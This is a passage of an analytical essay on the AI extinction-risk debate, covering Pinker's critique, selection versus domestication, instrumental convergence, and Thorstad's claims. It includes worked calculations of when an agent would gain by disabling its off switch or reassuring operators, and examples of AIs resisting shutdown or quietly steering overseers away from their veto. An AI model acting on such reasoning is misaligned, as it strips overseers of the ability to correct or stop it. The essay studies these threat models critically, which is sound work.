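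### The drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker can accept that a machine has goals, but he denies that greater intelligence would give it the goal of ruling over people. *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Shermer, 2017) quotes a 2015 passage in which he accuses pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

Pinker argues that a machine could be far more intelligent than any human without wanting to dominate anyone. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and says this ability does not determine what the goal is. He attributes the human appetite for power to natural selection in one species of primate, a process AI has not gone through.

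LeCun and Zador write in Scientific American that people tend to associate intelligence with social dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain it. Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017) offers pandas as a counterexample. They descend from the same predator as carnivorous bears, yet they are gentle and no less clever than other bears. Pinker's counterexample is women, whom he describes as an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without becoming ruthless conquerors. The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes this remark with approval in an essay for Human Progress, but adds in a footnote that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and do not let other people rewrite their goals. An AI could therefore have no wish to conquer and still resist being switched off.

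Defenders of instrumental convergence agree with Pinker that intelligence does not determine an agent's final goal. Their orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. But they draw a different conclusion from this, because agents with unrelated final goals may need the same means. Bostrom's example, which MIRI quotes, is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It would often have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats to itself. It would not want power for its own sake, just as Hawking's engineer does not want to dominate the ants whose hill he floods.

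MIRI also compares a dangerous AI to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them. The comparison illustrates harm without hatred well, but it is a poor answer to Pinker because invasive species are products of natural selection and cannot show how a machine without that history would behave.

The premise that AI has no such history is also open to some doubt. Language models learned from the writing of people whose ancestors evolved among rival primates, although the models did not evolve that way themselves. Boudry grants that this training lets them imitate lying and manipulation, even if they have no human motives.

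Pinker has a separate reply to the paperclip maximiser. In a passage reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he says that a system that pursued one goal and was oblivious to every other would be artificially stupid, and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent one and give it power. The charge of stupidity conflicts with his definition of intelligence as skill in reaching goals, under which a machine that outwits everyone to make paperclips is intelligent, however foolish its goal. His point about society is stronger, because people usually test a machine before they rely on it, but it depends on how careful AI developers are.

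Pinker has since become less confident on this question. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) turned down a public debate with Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 20%. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, Pinker still thought that the paperclip scenario confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate. But he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. If developers can be that reckless, it is harder to be sure that they would never give power to a badly designed system.

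Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* answers a letter from Pinker. It disputes, among other things, Pinker's view that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still. He may well be right, but his argument concerns how capable AI will become and doesn't establish what it will try to do.

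Pinker's separation of intelligence from goals also undermines some arguments on his own side. In *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, Rafizadeh warns against projecting human status-seeking onto AI. He then suggests that very high intelligence might favour kindness, and mentions that the most intelligent people tend to be among the kindest. Treating that pattern in people as evidence about AI is open to the same objection as projecting status-seeking onto it.

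### Natural selection or domestication

If natural selection gave animals a drive to survive, it might do the same for machines. It can act on any population, living or not, whose members differ, pass their traits on to their offspring, and leave more or fewer offspring because of those traits.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that the race between developers is already subjecting AI systems to natural selection, though nobody intends it to. Competition could meet the three conditions for natural selection. Developers release models that behave differently from one another. They reuse code, training data and sometimes weights, so new models resemble old ones. They build on the models that succeed and drop the ones that fail.

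A small advantage can have a large effect if it is repeated enough times. Suppose that 1% of AI systems are hard to replace, perhaps because they store a customer's records in a form that no other system can read. If this leads firms to make 10% more copies of each of these systems than of each other system in every round, the hard-to-replace systems will make up about half of the total after 48 rounds. This can happen even if nobody wants systems that are hard to replace and the systems themselves want nothing.

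In a paper replying to Hendrycks, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich argued that AI development today looks much more like the domestication of animals. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and they prefer friendly, obedient dogs. AI developers similarly decide which systems to keep and copy, and they select for cooperativeness, friendliness and obedience, according to Boudry's summary of the paper in his Human Progress essay.

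Domestication also involves variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. Puppies differ, they take after their parents, and only some grow up to breed. So Hendrycks and Boudry and Friederich could both be right, with selection shaping AI systems, as Hendrycks says, by making them tamer, as Boudry and Friederich say. They disagree about which traits get a system copied.

Obedience should be one of them, at least where customers can tell when a system has disobeyed. Selection does less to remove faults that customers don't notice, and it may encourage faults that they like. Boudry says that developers' selection has gone so far that ChatGPT and other language models are obsequious, though few developers would say they intended this. AI companies may also be less able than dog breeders to wait, because a company that withdraws a popular system over a hidden fault may lose customers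 to a rival that keeps selling a similar one. The comparison with domestication is therefore most convincing where developers can detect bad traits and can afford to reject the systems that have them.

Boudry makes an exception for AI systems that reproduce without human supervision, and he says that Pinker does too. He describes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's idea of a "Robotic Park", a fenced-off factory where millions of robots would fight for control and the winners would reproduce. The aim would be to breed the deadliest robot possible, which Boudry considers obviously reckless. He thinks AI is more likely to go feral by accident, as domestic animals sometimes do, by escaping from its breeders and replicating and combining in the wild. After millions of rounds of selection, the survivors would be hardy and would resist any attempt to switch them off. He therefore thinks a ban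 on self-replicating AI is probably justified.

This is a large exception, because a system would not need a drive to survive to escape. Computer worms spread without any such drive, and a careless or hostile person could release an AI system that copied itself in the same way. Perfect copies would not evolve, but if the copies varied, the ones that were hardest to delete would become more common. The escape could then produce a drive to survive that the original system lacked.

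If Pinker and Boudry are right, a machine's intelligence is no reason to expect it to enjoy power, and ordinary commercial development is unlikely to produce a machine that does. This counts against scenarios in which an AI seeks power for its own sake, but not against Bostrom's pi-calculating machine, which would seek resources only to calculate more digits. Boudry recognises that Bostrom's argument is separate, and rejects it mainly because designers can make an AI's goals conditional and limited in time.

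### People who use AI against others

The directed-harm view is older than modern AI. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener as saying that the danger comes "not from the machine itself but from what man makes of it." As an argument, the view could run as follows:

1. AI systems pursue only the goals that people give them.
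2. An AI system with a harmless goal will not do catastrophic harm.
3. So AI will do catastrophic harm only if people give it a harmful goal.

Its defenders seldom state the second premise, perhaps because it seems obvious to people who think of AI as a tool. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine summarises Searle as saying that computers have no will and so pose no danger unless people misuse them, as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactions. Fire is an awkward example because it has no will, yet it burns down many houses without arson.

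A more cautious version holds only that malicious people are the greater danger. A good argument for this is that some people already want to commit mass murder and lack only the means, which AI might provide. An AI acting without such people would need both the means and something that led it to use them. But this argument only ranks the two dangers. If misuse had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and undirected AI had a 1% chance, misuse would deserve more attention, but the 1% would still be too high to ignore.

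The journalist Carl Franzen defended the cautious version of this view during the public alarm of September 2026. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had then estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) replied that he was much more worried about people using AI to kill and harm one another.

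Franzen gives two reasons for not fearing AI itself. He believes that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence and would not try to exterminate people. This conflicts with Pinker's point that intelligence does not determine an agent's goals, and it does not rule out an AI killing people as a side effect. Franzen also argues that people could fight back with many tools, including equally powerful AI systems. That would help whatever the AI's motives were, but only if people could trust the systems they relied on.

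Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford, went further in an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*. He called extinction by AI a "made-up risk" that science fiction had made popular, and contrasted it with real dangers such as biological warfare. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* accepts that people could use AI to design deadly viruses, but argues that this danger also exists without AI and that the same systems could help develop vaccines quickly. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because someone would still have to make and distribute the vaccines before the virus had killed too many people.

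The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a broader and more detailed sceptical position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. They put more faith in defences against misuse that sit outside the AI model, such as email filters that catch fraudulent messages, than in training the model to refuse. They also include accidents among the risks of AI, so they do not claim that every serious harm needs a culprit.

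Several other sceptics make similar allowances. In his letter, Pinker takes seriously the danger from AI agents that lack proper constraints, as well as bioterrorism and cyberattacks. LeCun and Zador list failures in life-critical applications as well as weapons in the hands of bad actors. Such agents and failures can cause harm without anybody wanting it. These writers seem to accept that AI can do serious damage without anyone directing it, but doubt that the damage would ever reach the scale of extinction or a permanent loss of control.

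One can defend that doubt without a theory of what machines want. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, notes that an AI would have to want to take over, but grants this for the sake of argument and focuses on practical obstacles. The US military has over two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. People operate most of its equipment, which is generally locked up and not connected to the internet. Steckler once commanded a company with about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment, and he says AI agents in full control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled almost none of it.

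This is a better reason to doubt a robot coup than the claim that machines have no desires, because it would apply even to a machine that hated people. But it applies only to seizing power by force. AI would not have to defeat an army if people lost control because it had gradually replaced them in firms and government offices.

### Two meanings of "programmed goals"

In the claim that AI is dangerous only if people program harmful goals into it, "harmful goals" can mean goals that aim at harm or goals that lead to harm when a machine pursues them. Searle's example of the first kind was a robot whose programmers want it to kill every human it sees. Häggström's version of Bostrom's example illustrates the second. People program a machine to produce as many paperclips as it can. Paperclips are harmless, and any harm comes from how the machine makes them.

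Russell has described how a system with a harmless goal can cause harm. In a reply to sceptics, quoted by MIRI, he says that a system optimising a function of several variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be very bad for them.

An AI can cause harm without malice or a will of its own. In an example with invented numbers, an AI runs a paperclip factory that shares 100 units of water a day with a town. Its only objective is to make as many paperclips as possible, and each extra unit of water lets the factory make more. The AI therefore takes all 100 units and leaves the town with none. If the owner adds a rule that the town must receive at least 40 units, the AI takes the other 60.

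Russell's "often" is important because the AI pushes a neglected variable to an extreme only if doing so helps with something its objective covers. It will not repaint the town hall, because the colour has no effect on paperclips. The town is in danger because the factory can use its water. The AI also needs control over the water supply to cause this harm, so an owner who kept control of the valve could prevent it without rewriting the goal.

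The directed-harm view conflicts with instrumental convergence if "harmful goals" means goals of harming people. The factory's owner did not give the AI any such goal, and the town still lost its water. There is no conflict if the phrase means any goal whose pursuit does harm, because instrumental convergence is a claim about how harmless goals could become harmful in that sense when a capable system pursues them.

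LeCun's statement that "We set their goals" does not settle which meaning is right, because it would be true of both a robot built to kill and the AI in the paperclip factory. It may also overstate how much control people have over the goals an AI learns. Researchers rewarded the CoinRun agent for reaching the coin, but it learned to run to the end of the level instead.

Keeping AI away from terrorists and hostile states would not protect the town, because the factory's owner would pass a background check. To protect it, someone would have to notice, before the AI took over the water supply, that its instructions did not account for the people who drink the water.

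## How a harmless goal could lead to harmful means

Defenders of instrumental convergence see the AI in the paperclip factory as one example of a general pattern. They expect capable agents to seek resources, keep themselves running, protect their final goals, and improve their own abilities.

### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicts that, unless its designers take special precautions, a robot built to play chess will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

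He derives all this from the goal of playing chess. A switched-off robot plays no chess, so by its own standard almost any alternative is better. It needs computing power to run its algorithms, and Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, adds that it would also benefit from money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It has a reason to improve its own software, because learning more efficiently would make it play better from then on. But a careless change might leave it with a different goal, and it would then stop working towards chess, so it also has a reason to protect its goal.

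Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He doubts that simple barriers would be enough. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a talk on the paper, he says that if designers blocked an intelligent system's access to its own code, the system would treat the block as a problem to solve and might build a second machine to do the computations it could not do itself.

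The argument assumes that the robot pursues its goal consistently. Omohundro expects self-improvement to produce this consistency, because inconsistency wastes resources. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles until it ran out of money. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is less sure that agents would remove every such inconsistency. Removing them takes effort, and an agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit them may lose little by keeping them.

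Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge the agent has to resist. He points out that people do not normally have a drive to file their tax returns, but most have a reason to, since trouble with the tax office would interfere with their other plans.

### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, so we can't use it to predict which goals developers will actually give their systems.

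Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five such goals and, for each, gives reasons why an agent might not pursue it.

| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
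| Staying in operation | The agent can go on working towards its final goal | A copy with the same goal could do the work |
| Keeping its final goal | A future self with another goal would work towards something else | Others will make a deal only with an agent whose goals they trust |
| Greater intelligence | The agent makes better decisions | It can get reliable expert advice more cheaply |
| Better technology | The agent gets more from the same materials | Development costs more than it would save |
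| More resources | Almost any project can use matter and energy | Rivals already hold them, or they cost too much to obtain |

Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal that does better with less intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

Self-improvement may also be risky for an AI. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), which Peter Salib co-wrote, summarises his earlier argument that a rational AI might decline to build a more powerful version of itself. It would have no way to ensure that the new system shared its goals, the same problem human developers have now.

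An agent with a modest final goal may still seek a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check would add less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as using the resources had no downside for it and it had nothing better to do. If success adds 1 to the agent's score and each check subtracts 0.001, however, the agent will stop once the remaining chance of a mistake falls below 0.001, because another check could not gain it more than that.

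### Thorstad's three claims

Stuart Russell's best-known line on the subject, which Maarten Boudry quotes in Human Progress, is "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to stay in operation even if nobody had given it a survival instinct. That does not imply that it would hurt anyone to do so, let alone take over the world.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of the thesis often run together:

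1. Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of final goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

Bostrom asserts the first claim and infers the second from it. An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe by seeking power needs the third.

Thorstad does not dispute that power is useful. One of the few exceptions, mentioned in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, is an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. But Thorstad denies that usefulness is enough to predict what an agent will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does want his monthly salary, but earning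 it harms nobody. Few people would rob a bank, and far fewer want to rule the world, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

An AI might lack the values that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank. But a defender of the argument needs evidence that AI systems will lack those values, and the fact that money is useful is not such evidence.

Showing that AI systems will be misaligned in some way would not be enough, because the misalignment could be minor. Thorstad gives the example of a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. He describes two more serious faults. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent gives far too little weight to some ways in which people could lose power. In "rapid swamping", it values something else so highly that a feasible amount of it outweighs people's loss of power.

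Russell's cancer example, which Thorstad quotes, illustrates how a noble goal might lead to harm. Someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because a person dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours, the system has read all the medical literature and generated millions of untested compounds. Within weeks, it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to test the compounds.

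One death every 3.5 seconds is about nine million a year, and the trials would put about eight billion people at risk. A system trying to minimise cancer deaths would therefore choose this plan only if it was extremely confident of curing nearly everyone. The story makes more sense if the system's only goal is to find a cure as soon as possible. The danger then comes from measuring success only by speed, even though the person who gave the order wanted to save lives.

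### When disabling the off switch pays

Both of Thorstad's faults can appear in a simple calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task is worth 1 to an agent, and that the agent will complete it unless people switch it off first, which has a probability of 0.10. The agent can disable the switch at a cost of 0.02. It also puts a weight w on leaving people in control, and it loses w if it disables the switch. Its two options are worth:

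leave the switch alone: 0.90 × 1 = 0.90

disable the switch: 1 − 0.02 − w = 0.98 − w

It will disable the switch only if 0.98 − w is more than 0.90, which is the same as

0.10 > 0.02 + w.

An agent with w = 0 will disable the switch, although it has nothing against the people who control it. With w = 0.5, disabling the switch would be worth only 0.48, so the agent doesn't disable it, much as Thorstad leaves the bank alone.

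Now suppose that the task is worth 100 and nothing else changes. By disabling the switch, the agent gains 0.10 × 100 = 10 and loses 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52, so it disables the switch. To prevent this, w would have to be at least 9.98. The agent gives human control the same weight as before, but the larger task now outweighs it. Developers who tested the agent only on small tasks would have seen it leave the switch alone every time.

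Instead of being fixed, w could rise in proportion to the value of the task, so that a larger task would not outweigh human control. Many people treat promises, or other people's lives, in something like this way, and refuse to trade them away just because they would gain more. Limiting the value of tasks would also work. If no task could be worth more than 1, the agent could never gain more than 1 by disabling the switch, so w = 1 would always be enough.

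The calculation also assumes that disabling the switch always works. If the attempt might fail, and people would then switch the agent off immediately, the agent would need more than a 92% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile, even with w = 0 and a task worth 1. Raising the value of the task to 100 only lowers this to just over 90%, because the agent then also has more to lose if it fails. A weak agent may therefore behave well simply because its chance of success is too low to justify trying.

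Bostrom warns against relying on this kind of good behaviour. An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as this gets it more digits. If it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity, he writes, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn." In the calculation, its chance of success would have risen above the threshold.

Disabling one switch is also a far smaller act than disempowering humanity. The calculation supports Thorstad's second claim for agents with a small enough w. The third claim holds only if the same comparison favours a project that would require giving up vastly more than 0.02 and would meet far more resistance.

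An agent with a kind goal could still have a reason to interfere with human control. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an AI whose goal, human welfare, has been specified correctly. Killing people would defeat that goal, but the AI could keep them from ever overruling it without hurting anyone. If it was confident that it understood welfare and would make no mistakes, it would see any intervention as a threat to welfare. It might then make itself indispensable or influence the people who could overrule it, so that they kept the formal power to stop it but never used it.

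### Goals that allow for a stop

Boudry's main objection is that designers can choose goals without this incentive. He notes that no chess engine resists being switched off just before it delivers checkmate, because its goal is limited to one game, or even to a single move. He recommends that AI systems pursue a goal only while they are running and always subject to further instructions. Designers might also add a clause that sets the system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown.

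Suppose the agent's goal is "do this unless told to stop." If people tell it to stop and it does, it has met the goal and still gets 1. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 1. Disabling the switch cannot improve on that and carries a penalty of 0.02 + w, so even an agent with w = 0 will leave the switch alone. If the task is worth 100, the agent gets 100 whether or not people stop it, so a more valuable task gives it no more reason to disable the switch.

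This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that every intelligent agent must resist shutdown. Bostrom makes a weaker claim, which covers a wide range of goals but not all of them. People still dispute whether developers can reliably build agents with conditional goals and whether they will choose to.

Designers could try to make an agent accept shutdown by giving it as much value for obeying a stop order as for completing its task, but this is hard to get right. Suppose completing the task is worth 1 and the agent has only an 80% chance of doing so. Carrying on is then worth 0.8, but obeying an order to stop is worth 1, so the agent would gain by provoking someone into stopping it. The designers could reduce the value of stopping to 0.8, but they would have to keep adjusting it as the agent's chances changed. One contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*,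 wrote that people had so far failed to find a satisfying formal description of an AI that is indifferent to being shut down.

Boudry's clause about resistance has a different gap. It removes the agent's reason to resist once people try to switch it off, but the agent still scores nothing if it is shut down. If the agent could give up 0.02 of its score to reassure its operators so thoroughly that they never tried to switch it off, its expected score would rise from 0.90 to 0.98. The designers would have to decide whether reassurance counts as resistance, and they may want an agent that gives honest reassurance.

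A deadline mainly discourages very ambitious plans. An agent that has to fetch coffee within ten minutes may still gain by disabling its off switch for that long, but it has no time to benefit from building factories or overthrowing a government. Deadlines therefore do more to undermine Thorstad's third claim than his second.

An agent may also accept shutdown because it expects people to be right. Suppose half of the 0.10 chance of shutdown comes from cases where the agent is about to make a mistake worth −5 by its own standard. If it disables the switch, its expected score is 0.90 + 0.05 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 − 0.02 = 0.68. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 0.90, so the agent does that even if w is 0. Clark accepts that an agent uncertain of its goal would prefer to defer to people in this way, as long as they decide reasonably well when to intervene. This protection would weaken as the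 agent became more confident that it knew better than they did.

### Systems that understand what people mean

Thorstad thinks Russell's cancer example depends on a machine that receives its goal as a bare formula. He draws on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language models have considerable moral understanding and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded request.

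Thorstad tried the example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best. He asked it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, the reply was that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm.

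Thorstad responds similarly to cases where a system learns the wrong goal in training. In one, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad says any current language model could explain why this is a mistake. He expects such errors to become rarer as systems train on a wider range of situations.

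This is a good answer to stories in which a brilliant AI follows an order absurdly literally, but it is much weaker evidence about an AI's motives. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* argues that a system could be excellent at answering moral questions, and even at writing ethics papers, without caring about the answers. Thorstad himself points out that a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to tell them so. We would expect GPT-4o's reply from a well-meaning model, but a model that knew the right answer and didn't care about it would say the same.

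Unlike Dung's imaginary superintelligence, whose only final goal is paperclips, language models start by learning to imitate human text. AI Frontiers argues that this tends to give them roughly human goals as well as human reasoning. But developers give the newer "reasoning" models a second phase of training, which rewards correct answers to problems a computer can check, such as those in mathematics. This is closer to the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies that people sometimes find incomprehensible. Models trained this way might still understand people perfectly well while their goals become less human.

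AI Frontiers adds that even human-like goals would not guarantee safety, since people compete for scarce resources and sometimes use violence to get them. Some people rob banks, for example, even though Thorstad would not.

### Whether an agent would keep its goal

Omohundro and Bostrom both expect agents to protect their final goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require this.

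A critic in the LessWrong discussion gives a simplified version of an example from Southan's paper. Marian's goal is to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, and she doesn't press it. On the first day she has the goal and pursues it. On the second day she stops painting, but she no longer has the goal, so she isn't failing to pursue any goal she has. According to Southan and his co-authors, she is therefore never instrumentally irrational.

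Their argument is less strange in light of a debate about what instrumental rationality requires. On one view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* calls "wide-scope", someone who has an end but does not intend the necessary means can fix the inconsistency in several ways, such as adopting the means or giving up the end.

The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knowingly does something that will prevent it. Southan answers that she will no longer have the goal when it fails, so she will not be failing to achieve any goal she has at the time.

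The disagreement depends partly on how an agent evaluates the future. V₀ is its present goal, V₁ and V₂ are the goals it will have on the next two days, and s₁ and s₂ are the states of the world on those days. An agent that maximises V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) judges both days by its present goal, so it will press the button. An agent that maximises V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) judges each day by the goal it will have then, so it would do best to adopt a trivially easy goal, such as leaving the wall as it is. Southan says that the paper assumes neither formula and claims only that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail at anything it still cares about.

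Southan and his co-authors may be right about what rationality requires, but a developer who wants a two-day job done needs an agent that cares on the first day what state the wall will be in on the second. An agent successfully trained to care about this would press the button. Southan agrees there may be good reasons to expect AI systems to preserve their goals, and says the paper argues against the narrower claim that instrumental rationality alone would make them do so.

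The agent in the off-switch calculation has a reason to disable the switch, because it chooses while it is still running and ranks its options by how likely the task is to get done. One could try to extend the argument to shutdown, since a machine that is off has no goals to fail at, but the agent would have this reason even if leaving the switch alone were not irrational.

### Whether intelligence would correct a bad goal

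The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a superintelligent machine could reconsider its goal and recognise that the goal was bad. They say the usual case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. On their account, a machine needs general intelligence to escape human control, and this includes every kind of thinking that people are good at, including ethics. But the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at achieving whatever goal one has. Häggström (2021) sets out their argument and replies to it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

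Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. Believers in instrumental convergence expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never also realise that killing everyone is bad, or that it ought to reflect on its goal. They think the line between the thoughts it can have and those it can't is arbitrary.

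Häggström replies that the machine could consider all these thoughts. But to decide whether another goal would be better than its own, it needs a standard for comparing them. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and its existing goal will nearly always produce more.

His exception is a blackmailed paperclip maximiser. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser agrees, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as large as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The maximiser rewrites its goal for the sake of the paperclips.

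This defence depends on the claim that agents protect their goals, which Southan and his co-authors dispute. If they are right, the maximiser could abandon its goal of making paperclips without being irrational. But their argument gives no reason to expect that its next goal would be any better for people.

Häggström also concedes that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a stable final goal of this kind is possible. The reply would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would compel the agent to act on them. He is sceptical that all three conditions hold. Even if they did, people might not be safe. Bostrom has considered that morality might require creating as much pleasure as possible, which would give a superintelligence a moral reason to turn human bodies into something that produces pleasure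 more efficiently.

Dung argues that the third condition would protect people less than it seems to. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truth, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism. In its strong form, internalism says that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. Dung points out that this is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but this would not have prevented the deaths.

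The philosopher Peter Railton's objection is harder to dismiss. He suggests, partly from evidence about psychopaths' cognitive deficits, that general learning and moral sensitivity may depend on each other as they develop. If so, a highly intelligent system without moral sensitivity might be possible but unusual. Dung replies that moral ability is different from moral motivation. He also points out that developers can train a system to be excellent at maximising almost any reward, including a game score that it collects by going round in circles. But he leaves open whether training on an arbitrary reward could produce a system that handles a wide range of complex real-world tasks. Orthogonality is therefore easier to defend as a claim about which systems are possible than as a claim about which ones people are likely to build.

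### Goals as random draws

Some people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe treat an AI's final goal as a random draw from all possible goals. As AI Frontiers describes this reasoning, relatively few of these goals are compatible with humanity's survival, so a powerful AI will probably have a destructive one.

A random draw can be a poor model of something people choose for a purpose. Sea covers about 71% of the Earth's surface, but a driver picked at random is very unlikely to have a destination at sea. Developers likewise train systems for particular uses, and they can discard many that behave badly. There is also no obvious way to count possible goals, and the chance of drawing a destructive one depends on how one counts them. Making paperclips could be one goal, or a million goals with a different target number in each.

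Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can hardly predict or shape the goals that current training methods produce, which is a better reason for pessimism than a count of possible goals. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they expect a superintelligence to care about many strange things, none of which would be best served by keeping people happy, alive and free. Their argument depends on how training works, so experiments on trained systems can count for or against it. Even if researchers cannot predict the goals, that would not make all possible goals equally likely, and systems that learned from human writing may tend to have goals similar to human ones.

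Clark avoids the random draw by starting with an agent that already has a settled goal. If people might intervene and set this goal back, the agent would do better if they were less likely to intervene, however rare such agents are. But he concedes that this gives only the direction of the incentive. Without knowing its size, nobody can predict whether the agent will act on it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow supposes for the sake of argument that desires are random, and even then he finds only biases towards certain kinds of choices. Thorstad thinks that theorists began trying to prove mathematically that AI agents would seek power because informal arguments had left so many people unconvinced.

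## What the theorems about power-seeking prove

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room where it can stay in place A or place B. We know nothing about what the agent values, so we assign the values 1, 2 and 3 at random to shutdown, A and B. There are six ways to do this.

| Value of shutdown | Value of A | Value of B | Best end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | B |
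| 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | B |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |

In four of the six assignments, the best end state is in the room, so the agent will avoid shutdown. This happens because more of the possible end states are in the room, not because the agent has a survival instinct.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned this kind of count into theorems. It is the best-known attempt to prove mathematically what Omohundro and Bostrom had argued in words.

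### States, rewards and discounting

The theorems use the same formalism of states, actions and rewards as Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, except that the reward R(s) depends only on the agent's current state s. The environment has a finite number of states and actions. A policy is a rule that specifies the agent's action in each state.

Most agents in this model care less about later rewards than about earlier ones. A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, measures how patient they are. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its face value, so the agent's total is

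R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

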